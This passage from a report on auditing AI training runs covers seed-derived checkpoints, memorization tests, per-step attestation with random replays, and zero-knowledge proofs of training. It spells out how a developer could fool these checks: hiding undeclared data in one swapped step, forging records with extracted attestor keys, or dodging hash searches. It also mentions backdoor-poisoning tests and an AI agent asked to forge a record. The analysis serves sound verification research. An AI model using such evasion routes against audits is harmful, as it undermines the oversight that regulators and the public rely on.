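*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

H is a public hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. The number *r*, which has only 32 bits, lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators then turn the seed *s* into the initial weights and a shuffled order for the documents. The developer holds out the last documents in that order as a validation set, a sample of similar text not used in training.

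Suppose the developer trains on 400 million documents, including one hazardous paper, and later declares a dataset without the paper. The verifier recomputes the seed from the declared documents and gets initial weights unrelated to those in the first checkpoint. The check takes little more than 400 million hashes. Choi and colleagues use this check to rule out forged logs like those of Kong and colleagues.

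The developer could also try to replace the first checkpoint and claim that the new starting point and order led to the final model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is practically impossible. Reordering the units within a layer of a neural network does not change what the network does, so every trained model has an enormous number of equivalents with rearranged weights. Training from a random starting point could end near any of them, and almost certainly will not end near the one the developer needs. The argument assumes that the equivalents lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove, and it fails for simple linear models, which end up with the same weights from any starting point. It also does not rule out documents designed to push the weights in a chosen direction from almost any position, though Choi and colleagues knew of no way to construct them.

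The scheme requires the data before training begins. If the developer adds datasets during the run, they can compute a new seed for each, as long as each is large. The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during training.

The seed also covers only the documents the developer declares. A developer could compute it correctly from the filtered corpus, train on those documents in the right order, and mix in undeclared data. The initial weights and the order of the declared documents would still be correct.

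### The memorization test

Besides replaying segments, a verifier can look for traces that the declared documents left in the checkpoints. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts a document. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define the memorization score as

M(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on *d*).

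Suppose that at one checkpoint the average validation loss is 3.40 and the loss on a particular document is 3.42, so M, the validation loss minus the document's loss, is −0.02. The developer says it trained on the document in the next segment. At the following checkpoint the validation loss is 3.38 and the document's loss is 3.33, so M is 0.05. The increase of 0.07 suggests that the model was trained on the document between the two checkpoints.

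In honest runs, the average score of a segment's documents was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment and fell as training continued. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small. In the smallest model Choi and colleagues tested, which had 70 million weights, the pattern had nearly vanished in the last 18 checkpoints.

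A verifier can use the jumps to check the order of the documents. If the declared order is wrong, a document from the segment has a 50% chance of showing a larger jump than the median of the whole training set. Suppose the verifier samples 100 documents from the segment and 70 exceed the median. With a wrong order, 70 or more would exceed it only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the verifier can be fairly sure the order is right.

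The jumps also limit how much declared data the developer could have skipped. A verifier can note the value below which the lowest 10% of jumps in the validation set fall. Few documents from the training segment should have jumps that small, unless the developer left them out, in which case they behave like validation documents. If the developer skipped a share *κ* of the segment, the fraction *q* of its documents below the cut-off is

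*q* = (1 − *κ*) *q*₀ + *κ* · 0.10,

where *q*₀ is the fraction that would fall there if the developer had trained on everything. Since *q*₀ cannot be negative, *κ* is at most *q* / 0.10. If the verifier finds 1% of the segment's documents below the cut-off, the developer skipped no more than 10% of them. If it finds 6%, the limit rises to 60%, which does not prove that anything is missing but is a good reason to replay the segment.

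### What the 2023 experiments caught

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the data, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They repeated several tests on three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models and published the exact order of their data. All of these training runs are very small by current standards.

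One kind of false transcript joins two training runs. The developer claims that the final model comes from the declared run, but the model actually trained on other data before the join. In the experiment, the switch came after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved abnormally far at that point, which would prompt a verifier to replay the segment. Memorization scores also revealed the switch, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data the developer claimed to have used before the join.

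A developer could hide the sudden movement by inserting made-up checkpoints that lead gradually from one model to the other. Choi and colleagues found that the validation loss curve could look perfectly smooth in such a transcript. But the made-up checkpoints failed the memorization test, even with a sample of 1% of the data, because no model had trained on the documents that supposedly lay between them.

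Another experiment covered the case where a developer claims to have used more data than it did. A developer might do this after promising to include safety training, or to hide that other documents took up part of the run. The limit on skipped data distinguished honest segments from segments missing as little as 5% of their documents, consistently across 20 random seeds. It worked well on the two larger Pythia models but not on the smallest.

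Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one training segment at a time, either 50% more web text or 5% more text in the form of code from GitHub. The memorization test showed no difference from an honest run, because the verifier can only measure the loss on documents it knows about. The weights did move further than usual in the affected segments, though, and when the verifier retrained those segments on the declared data alone, the result differed from the recorded checkpoint by more than hardware noise could explain.

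### Undeclared data and the price of finding it

A developer that wants to conceal a missing filter would most naturally leave the hazardous documents out of its declaration. The weaker half of the protocol, detecting omitted data, is therefore the important one for filtering.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the verifier needs extra compute equal to 1.3% of the original training. This covers computing the loss for the equivalent of four 1% samples of the data and assumes that running a model on a document takes a third as much compute as training on it. It excludes replays, each of which would add 5.6% for the GPT-2 run because that run had only 18 segments.

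More frequent checkpoints make each replay cheaper. Suppose the hypothetical developer's 400 million documents contain 500 billion tokens, and it saves 1,000 checkpoints. Each segment then has about 500 million tokens, almost the same as in the GPT-2 experiment. If the full run costs $100 million, one replay costs $100,000 and 20 replays cost $2 million. Suppose also that the developer secretly trains on the 24,453 specialist papers, which have 10,000 tokens each. The table shows how likely 20 randomly chosen replays are to include at least one affected segment.

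| Segments that contain the papers | Extra text in each, compared with the declared text | Chance that 20 replays include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.49% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.049% | 100% |

If all the papers are in one segment, random replays will probably miss it, but the weights would move unusually far during that segment, as in the experiment with 50% more text, so the verifier could replay it first. If the developer spreads the papers over ten segments, each has about 5% extra text, the smallest amount that Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2. In another experiment, on the smallest Pythia model, replays detected an addition of about 3%. If the papers are spread over 100 segments or more, the verifier would almost certainly replay a segment that contains some of them, but would have to recognise a deviation far smaller than any in the experiments.

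Rounding error limits what a replay can detect, and less of it builds up over a shorter segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could rerun a suspicious segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, and the verifier could then repeat the tests on those. This would also help a verifier that cannot afford the same hardware, although the developer would be producing the new evidence itself. The extreme version of this approach is to log every step, as Liu and Sharma do.

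The tests can miss small additions in a few segments, so they cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. Choi and colleagues also list small direct changes to the weights and misreported settings as possible gaps. For example, a developer might report a higher learning rate than it used, to make a suspicious weight change look normal.

### Later attacks and defences

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed a proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate attack as an unsolved problem. Later work has worked on individual weaknesses. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forgery as a game that a cheater wins by finding a batch without the deleted data whose gradient is nearly the same as the original's. The two batches may differ in size. The paper offers defences against the two published ways of finding such a batch, random search and replacing each deleted item with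 its nearest neighbour. These defences would not stop a developer that omits documents from its declaration, because it does not need to forge a batch.

*PoTS* (2025), short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, moves the checks into the training run, so an auditor can notice a problem before the developer has finished. The auditor runs the training step several times with different random variation and sets the tolerance from the spread of the results. This answers part of Fang and colleagues' complaint about fixed tolerances. The paper tests the method on three language models in which an attacker tries to plant a backdoor by poisoning 10% to 75% of each batch. Even 10% is 20 times the share of extra text in the table's 100-segment case.

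## Recording every training step and replaying a few

Rounding noise that builds up between saved checkpoints can hide small amounts of undeclared data. Recording every step would leave much less room to hide it, but this is practical only if each record is small. A copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 81,000 terabytes. Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, instead saves a short fingerprint of the weights at each step. They built it mainly so that researchers could trust each other's results without repeating expensive runs, but an auditor of a filter needs the same evidence about what went into each step.

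### One record per step

A training step starts from the weights, a batch of text and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer's state usually contains running averages of past gradients. A program called the attestor runs alongside the training code on the developer's machine and writes a record of each step with these entries:

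- a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state before the step
- two hashes of the batch
- a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the optimizer state after the step
- a random draw that decides whether the attestor replays the step, and the result if it does

The "after" entries of one record must match the "before" entries of the next. Each record also contains the attestor's digital signature and a hash of the previous record. The attestor uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it, so someone who steals a key partway through the run cannot rewrite the earlier records.

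The chain's opening record fixes the starting weights and a hash of the compiled program for one training step. Liu and Sharma also limit the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training text in it. The 24,453 specialist papers, at 10,000 tokens each, would take up about half a gigabyte, far more than the program for a training step should need. The starting weights could also hide something, and although the verifier receives a copy of them, Liu and Sharma offer no test of whether they are random. For a model trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the initial weights from the dataset's hashes would close this gap.

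### Fingerprinting the weights

To make a fingerprint, the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. Suppose one row of weights is (3, 1, 2) and the random matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The product is

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.48 = 3.40.

Changing any one weight changes the total, so a cheat would have to change at least two, for example to (3.8, 1, 1), which also gives 3.40. In general, if the random matrix has *l* columns, a change that keeps the product the same has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it changes. With ten columns and rows of 1,000 weights, that means at least 11 of the 1,000 weights in each changed row.

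The random matrix is public, so a developer could look for harmful changes that keep the fingerprint the same. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights. They searched for changes that kept the fingerprint the same and altered the model's output on chosen malicious text but not on ordinary text. They found none that changed the output on the malicious text much without also ruining the output on ordinary text.

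### Asking whether a text was used

The rolling hash of each batch lets an auditor search the training run for a passage. In Liu and Sharma's example code, the hash covers every overlapping stretch of 32 tokens. An auditor with the 24,453 papers can hash every 32-token stretch in them and look for matches. Some matches would be innocent, because licence notices and quoted abstracts can easily be longer than 32 tokens.

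For quick searches, Liu and Sharma's website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that sometimes reports false matches but never misses a real one. This suits an audit of data filtering, since the auditor can follow up false matches. However, a developer could avoid a match by changing one token in every 32. Anyone who can run such searches can also test guesses about a private corpus.

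The search covers only the batches in the chain, and those batches may not have come from the filtered corpus. To test this, an auditor could pick random steps, ask the developer to reveal the documents in those batches, and verify each against the corpus's Merkle root. But a text's absence from the chain proves little if the run also used text that the chain leaves out. The random replays check for such omissions.

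### Replaying one step in a hundred

The attestor records the state before and after each step, then makes a random draw to decide whether to replay the step. It computes the draw from that record, the previous record and a one-time number for the run, and replays about 1% of steps. The developer cannot know while computing a step whether the attestor will check it, because the draw depends on the finished record. The verifier also counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a developer could restart until the draws missed every bad step.

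The replay happens on the same GPUs moments later, so it normally gives exactly the same weights. Undeclared text therefore causes a mismatch whether it adds 0.05% or 50% to a batch.

The attestor needs the earlier state in order to replay a step. It recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, but it has to copy the optimizer state out of the GPU beforehand. If it makes a copy only every *N* steps, it must redo (*N* − 1)/2 extra steps on average to reach the one it wants. With a copying cost of *γ*, a cost of *ε* to redo a step and a replay rate of *p*, the average extra cost per training step is

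*γ* / *N* + *p* · *ε* · (*N* − 1) / 2.

Suppose a copy costs a tenth as much as a training step and *p* is 1%. Copying at every step then adds 10% to the cost of training, while copying at every fifth step adds 4%.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the largest test, with the model split across two Nvidia H100 GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Much of the copying happened while the GPUs were exchanging data anyway. The attestor does the replays, so the verifier only has to check the chain, which a single processor core can do as the records arrive. All the tests used far fewer GPUs than the thousands in a frontier run.

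In other tests, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training text. By replaying 1% of steps, they caught nearly every attack large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. Choi and colleagues' memorization test could not reliably detect added text. Liu and Sharma also compared their system with probabilistic audits, which Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia proposed in 2026 for training on a decentralized network of machines. Liu and Sharma report that these audits also replay a random sample of steps, but were much slower because they have to save the full training state.

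### How much undeclared data gets through

The attacks in these tests were spread evenly over the run, which suits random replays. The chance of catching at least one step that contains undeclared text follows the same formula as random draws from a corpus, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is now the replay rate and *k* the number of such steps. At a replay rate of 1%, the chance is 99% if 459 steps contain undeclared text but only about 10% if ten do.

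If the hypothetical developer trains on its 500 billion tokens in batches of five million, training takes 100,000 steps. The specialist papers contain about 245 million tokens, enough to fill 49 batches.

| Steps with undeclared text | Caught at 1% replay | Caught at 5% replay | Replay rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 37% |
| 49 | 39% | 92% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 4.5% |
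| 459 | 99% | over 99.9% | 1% |

Here the developer is least likely to be caught if it packs the papers into as few steps as possible, whereas with checkpoints it did best to spread them thinly. If the papers make up 11% of each of 459 batches, the developer will almost certainly be caught, but if they fill 49 whole batches, it probably won't be.

Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem supports the table's figures, but only for some kinds of cheating. The replay compares the whole optimizer state, so if that state is wrong, the chance of missing the step is at most 1 − *p*. Training on undeclared text changes the state when the optimizer keeps running averages of gradients, as the widely used Adam does. If only the weights are wrong, the replay compares their fingerprints and one randomly chosen weight. When a change doesn't alter the fingerprints, only the check of that one weight can catch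 it. If such a change affects 11 of 100 million weights, the chance of catching it is about one in a billion per step. The theorem has to cover this worst case, so its general bound is too weak to be useful. This may matter little for filtering, since training on undeclared text normally changes nearly all the weights and therefore the fingerprint.

More seriously, the bound depends on the number of bad steps, not on how much each one changes the model. The developer could copy the current weights to another cluster, train on all 49 batches there, and load the result back as if it came from one ordinary step. The chain would then contain a single bad step, which replaying 1% of steps would catch 1% of the time. A 1% risk of losing a $100 million run would still deter a developer that stood to save $830,000, but not one that valued the unfiltered model at $100 million.

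The swap would move the weights between 7 and 49 times as far as an ordinary step, if the 49 hidden steps are of normal size. The fingerprints don't show this because they are hashes. But the attestor could record the size of every weight change and always replay the largest, in addition to the randomly drawn steps. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this kind of signal to audit companies that fine-tune models for customers. It seals a record of the loss and the size of the weight change at each step, and replays more of the steps that look suspicious. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% when the company had used the wrong learning rate. The audit took 38% longer when the company had skipped updates that did not look suspicious, so auditors need random replays as well as targeted ones.

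### Trusting the attestor

These percentages assume the attestor is honest, yet it runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma ship it as an obfuscated virtual machine, a program scrambled so that whoever runs it cannot easily read its code or extract its keys. They assume that a developer cannot imitate this program, or alter it without breaking the chain. If a developer did extract the keys, it could sign a valid-looking record of a run that never happened. The verifier would have no independent check, because the attestor also runs the replays.

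To test the assumption, Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional security audit, and they describe some of their tamper protections as "best-effort". A state that would spend $100 million on a forged record could afford a team of reverse engineers for months. A stronger alternative in the formal proof is to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the attestor ran correctly, but Liu and Sharma chose the obfuscated version for speed.

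### Making training repeatable

A verifier that replayed steps on its own machines wouldn't need to trust the developer's attestor. But a difference in the last digit of one weight would change the hash and make an honestly recorded step look false, so the developer would have to train in deterministic mode.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much determinism slowed the training of Llama 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on eight H100s. Training steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the delay came from computing gradients for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. For the hypothetical $100 million run, determinism would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million, or two to ten times as much as the filter.

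Those measurements used a layout in which the GPUs can exchange data deterministically at almost full speed. Many large runs also use tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of every layer and the GPUs add up their partial results. The usual fast method for adding them gave inconsistent results on transfers above 128 megabytes. The two settings that gave consistent results reduced the bandwidth by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the faster one could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although much of this delay may overlap with other work. They have not measured this in a full training run, and propose writing a custom routine to avoid the slowdown.

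Hardware faults would cause mismatches even in deterministic training. Large data centres have roughly one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run of ten million GPU-hours would have between 100 and 1,000. If each error affected a different step, replaying 1% of steps would hit between one and ten of them on average in an honest run. Liu and Sharma's verifier rejects a run after any failed replay, so it would reject most honest developers at that scale. A verifier that allowed ten failed replays could easily pass a run with 459 bad steps, which would cause fewer than five on average. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such faults from deliberate changes as an open problem.

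### Repeating the whole run

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a different approach, in which a client accepts the trained model by default. If the client becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the entire run. Trainer and auditor each put hashes of their checkpoints into a Merkle tree and compare roots. If the roots differ, they work down the trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the short stretch of training that led to that checkpoint.

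This only works if honest parties with different GPUs get identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the auditor calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which usually removes the discrepancy. However, results near a rounding boundary can still round differently. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

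Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The log for GPT-2 took up about 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for 500 billion tokens would take up about 18,000 terabytes even for a model that small, although the auditor uses fewer than one in ten million of the logged entries. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training spread across many machines.

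The trainer could try to steer the model by choosing which way to round, but it would still have to use the declared data. In the tests, it could choose the direction of only about 20 to 25 of the millions of roundings in each step. At least one auditor has to be honest, and the trainer has to share its data and weights with the auditors. An honest auditor would catch even a single bad step, including the one-step swap that random replays would probably miss. For the hypothetical developer's run, that audit would cost $130 million to $170 million.

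Gensyn's *Verde*, a system for training on networks of untrusted computers, reduces the judge's work further by narrowing a dispute to the first operation where the two sides disagree. The auditor still has to repeat the run to find out whether there is anything to dispute.

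## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An auditor who repeats training steps needs to see the developer's data and weights. If the developer repeats its own steps, the auditor has to trust the developer's software. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both problems. The developer computes the proof on its own machines, and the auditor can check it quickly without seeing the corpus or the model. But producing the proof takes far more work than the computation it covers, and training a large model already takes a lot of computation. Researchers have tried proving every training step, proving only some property of the finished model, and recording the whole run but proving randomly chosen parts of it.

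### From a computation to equations

A proof system first rewrites the computation as a set of equations. Suppose a developer has two secret weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and wants to prove that they turn the inputs 2 and 4 into the output 26. With *a* and *b* as the intermediate results, the equations are

*a* = 2*w*₁, *b* = 4*w*₂, *a* + *b* = 26.

The weights 3 and 5 satisfy all three equations, but so do 5 and 4. The developer therefore has to commit to its weights beforehand, and the proof needs more equations that tie *w*₁ and *w*₂ to the commitment.

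A verifier who checked every equation directly would do as much work as the original computation and would see the weights. Many proof systems instead pack all the values into polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, so that if even one equation is false, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials with highest power *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the verifier picks a random point from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, a false claim has about a 1 in 2²²⁴ chance of passing. The prover mixes in random values, so the answer at that point reveals nothing about the weights.

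The verifier has little work to do, but the prover has to process every intermediate value with cryptographic operations. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) estimate that the most compact proofs take at least a thousand times as much computation as the training. Most such systems also have to hold the entire computation in memory. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a simple linear model ran out of memory with a dataset of only 2,000 points.

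### Why training is hard to prove

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices. Each matrix product in the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, leads to two more in the backward pass, when the training program computes the gradient. Provers can avoid repeating most of this work in the proof by using Freivalds' algorithm. To check a claim that A · B = C, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares A · (B · *r*) with C · *r*. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the prover claims that C has the rows (4, 6) and (11, 12). With *r* = (1, 5), A · (B · *r*) is (34, 70) and C · *r* is (34, 71), so the claim is false, and the 11 should be 10. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes a billion small multiplications and the check takes about three million.

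Rounding adds steps to a proof of training. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so they usually store fractions at a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, 1.25 becomes 125 and 2.50 becomes 250. Their product is 31,250, which the prover must cut to 312 to return to the original scale. Cutting off digits is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the prover supplies the remainder, 50, and shows that 31,250 = 100 × 312 + 50 and that the remainder is in a public table of the numbers 0 to 99. Tables also handle the non-linear functions in a neural network, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities. Each use of a table adds to the proof.

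A proof with fixed-scale numbers also covers a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. The difference may not matter for a single model answer, but in training, small differences build up until the weights no longer match, as Jia and colleagues found when they replayed runs. The developer can either train in the proof's arithmetic from the start or prove the rounding that its GPUs did.

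Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving floating-point arithmetic directly takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. The proof has to split every number into its sign, exponent and digits and then reproduce the rounding rule. Freivalds' algorithm doesn't work on floating-point numbers because the two sides of its comparison add the same numbers in different orders. They therefore round differently, and the check would reject a correctly computed result.

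### Proving every update

Garg and colleagues defined a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that the prover has a dataset matching one commitment and a model matching another, and that the declared training algorithm produces the model from the dataset. This is very nearly claim 3, that the run used the committed corpus and nothing else. If the proof covers every update from a committed starting point, a developer cannot add undeclared data, whether spread thinly over many steps or packed into one.

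One design makes proofs of training practical by combining two kinds of proof. Compact proofs handle the additions and multiplications, and a method called MPC-in-the-head handles the rounding. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates a group of parties who each hold a random-looking share of the numbers, and commits to everything each party saw. The verifier then opens a few parties at random to check that they followed the rules, but too few to reveal the numbers. Rounding takes little computation with this method, but using it for everything would make the proof as large as the computation being proved.

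They tested the combination on logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and adds up the results. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about one second. The prover needed 518 seconds to prove the training and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, about 4,200 times as long as the training in total. This excludes a preparatory phase that they did not time. The developer can reuse the data checks when training another model on the same dataset. Verification took less than half a minute. If cost rose by the same factor of 4,200, proving the hypothetical developer's $100 million run would cost $420 billion.

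Later systems cover neural networks, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) collects published running times for several of them. Kaizen (2024) proves complete training steps for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Proving each step takes 882 seconds, and verifying the proof takes 130 milliseconds. ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per step for an image classifier with 3.5 million weights. zkDL combines the steps for image classifiers with tens of millions of weights into a single compact circuit.

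VeriLoRA brought this approach to language models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights takes about 250 seconds on one A100 GPU. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones. The table multiplies these measured times by 100,000, the number of steps in the hypothetical run.

| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | 100,000 steps, one at a time |
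|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds | 1.0 year |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds | 2.8 years |
| VeriLoRA | Added weights on a 13-billion-weight language model | about 250 seconds | 9.5 months |

A developer that saved the weights after every step could prove many steps at once, so the waiting time is not the main obstacle. VeriLoRA's 100,000 steps would take only about 7,000 GPU-hours, but each covers one small batch and updates only the added weights, while a step in the hypothetical run processes five million tokens and updates every weight. If Kaizen's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single step for a model with 405 billion weights would take about 13 months, and 100,000 steps would take about 110,000 years of machine time. This crude extrapolation ignores the larger batches. In a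 study of how to verify international agreements on AI, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving would cost about 500,000 times as much as training, which would be $50 trillion for the hypothetical run.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step with 2,048 tokens. These self-reported figures need independent confirmation. The system also replaces the GPU's arithmetic with fixed-scale approximations, which reportedly raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 2% to 3%.

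Even if these proofs required no computation, they would do little to verify a pretraining filter. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning covers only changes to a finished base model, which would already have been trained on any virology papers the developer failed to remove.

### Proving that a model is close to the best one

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that even with a full proof of training, a developer can bias the model by picking the random seed and then running the training algorithm correctly. Choi and colleagues limited this freedom by computing the seed from the documents. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best model for the committed dataset, without proving how it was trained.

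For convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point, like a bowl, a prover can show that a model is close to the best one without proving each training step. Suppose the dataset is the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model is a single number trained to minimise its average squared distance to them. The best model is their average, 5. A prover with the model 5.01 can show that it is within 0.01 of the best one by computing the slope of the error at 5.01, which takes one pass through the data. The size of the proof does not depend on how many steps the training took.

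Such a proof gives some evidence about the data, because a different dataset usually has a different best model. But a prover could add undeclared data and stay within the tolerance. If the prover had also trained on a fifth number, 5.05, the average would be exactly 5.01, and the model would still pass as trained on only the four declared numbers. A few hazardous records in a large dataset could also move the best model by less than the tolerance. The method does not apply to large language models, because training a neural network is not a convex problem and has no single best set of weights to measure from.

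### Proving a link to an approved dataset

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) tries to show, without proving any training step, that a language model learned from an approved dataset. An authority, such as a hospital, hashes its dataset into a tree and signs a description of the dataset that includes the tree's root. A company fine-tunes a base model on the dataset and calculates how much each weight changed. It then multiplies each change by its own pseudorandom number, derived from the company's commitments to the signed description, and adds up the results.

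For example, if two weights changed by 0.2 and −0.1 and the numbers on the list are 3 and 5, the sum is 3 × 0.2 + 5 × (−0.1) = 0.1. The proof shows that the signature is valid, that the changes are the difference between the old and new weights, and that the sum is correct.

All of this would be true whatever text had produced the changes. A company with the hospital's signed description could fine-tune on different data, build the list from that description, and still produce a valid proof. The formal definition of soundness that Namazi and colleagues give does not count this as cheating, because the signature is genuine and a prover cheats only if the proof contains a signature that the authority never issued. They nevertheless claim a statistical guarantee that only exposure to the claimed data could have produced the model.

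The proof establishes only that the company has a signed description of some dataset and knows two sets of weights with a certain difference between them. It does not show that the model with those weights wrote the response the user received, since it only hashes the prompt and response together with the commitment to the description. Because it proves so little, it takes little computation. In the main benchmarks, a laptop took about 1.5 seconds to produce a proof for 32 layers, although a comparison with other systems in the same paper gives 122 seconds. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a system such as Kaizen to prove that the training was correct, which would bring back the computation they set out to avoid.

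### Proving how a model performs on chosen text

Liang and colleagues prove a claim about the trained model's behavior, without making any claim about its training data. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test passages, so the developer cannot tune the weights to the test. The developer runs the committed model on the passages and proves the result without revealing the weights.

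The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it needs does not grow with the length of training. For a passage of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These totals are partly estimates, because the researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic inputs of the right size and added up the results, interpolating between measured sizes for some operations. They did not time a complete proof on a real model. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, took more than half the proving time for the smaller models. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer does this only once per model.

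The system that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training proves only an evaluation result, which is that a particular set of weights, after conversion to whole numbers, has a particular loss on particular passages. The proof would be equally valid however the developer obtained those weights, even by training on the unfiltered corpus.

Liang and colleagues' system could help an auditor test checkpoints without access to the weights. A developer could use it to prove the two losses that Choi and colleagues' memorization test compares at each checkpoint, one for declared documents and one for held-out text. For a model with about a billion weights, proving the loss on 100 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, or 200 passages of 512 tokens, would take two to three hours per checkpoint. A held-out sample of the same size would double that time. The auditor would see the sampled documents,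 and the test would still miss undeclared documents.

### Recording the whole run and proving samples

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for verifying what happened during training. It is a blueprint rather than a working system. The developer commits to a detailed record of the entire run, then proves only the parts that an auditor picks at random. Three sources of evidence, called anchors, support the record.

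The first anchor is a specification of one training step, which lists the model's layers, the number format, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, and the rule for drawing batches from the corpus. The developer keeps the specification secret and includes its hash in the commitment it publishes before the run. The developer then takes one training step on documents the auditor picks at random and proves that the step followed the specification, which connects the commitment to a real computation.

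Network traffic provides the second anchor. The developer produces every hash in the record, so without an outside check it could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The servers in a large run exchange numbers at every step, and the auditor installs a passive device on the cables between them to hash this traffic. Since training is deterministic, the developer can later reproduce the traffic for any step and prove that the numbers in its record also went over the cable. A network card with signed firmware could do the same on existing clusters, but it would be weaker against an opponent who can tamper with the firmware or the supply chain.

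The third anchor is a set of hashes of intermediate results. At every step, the GPUs hash six arrays from each layer: its input, its output, and four arrays from the attention calculation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights and 126 layers, they hash about 35 gigabytes of data per step.

The auditor picks a random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it, but reveals the seed only after the developer's record is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove, so the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. For each selected step, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation on its GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves that a program ran correctly. The program in the virtual machine checks the results against the recorded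 hashes and recalculates a random sample of them, rather than repeating the whole training step.

Checking only that sample greatly reduces the number of equations. One matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B produces a matrix with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 34 million numbers. Each is a sum of 16,384 products, and at 90 equations per product the whole matrix takes about 5 × 10¹³ equations. Recalculating 4,605 of the numbers takes about 7 × 10⁹ equations, some 7,300 times fewer. For a full step, forward and backward, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2.6 × 10¹³ equations with sampling and 5.5 × 10¹⁸ without.

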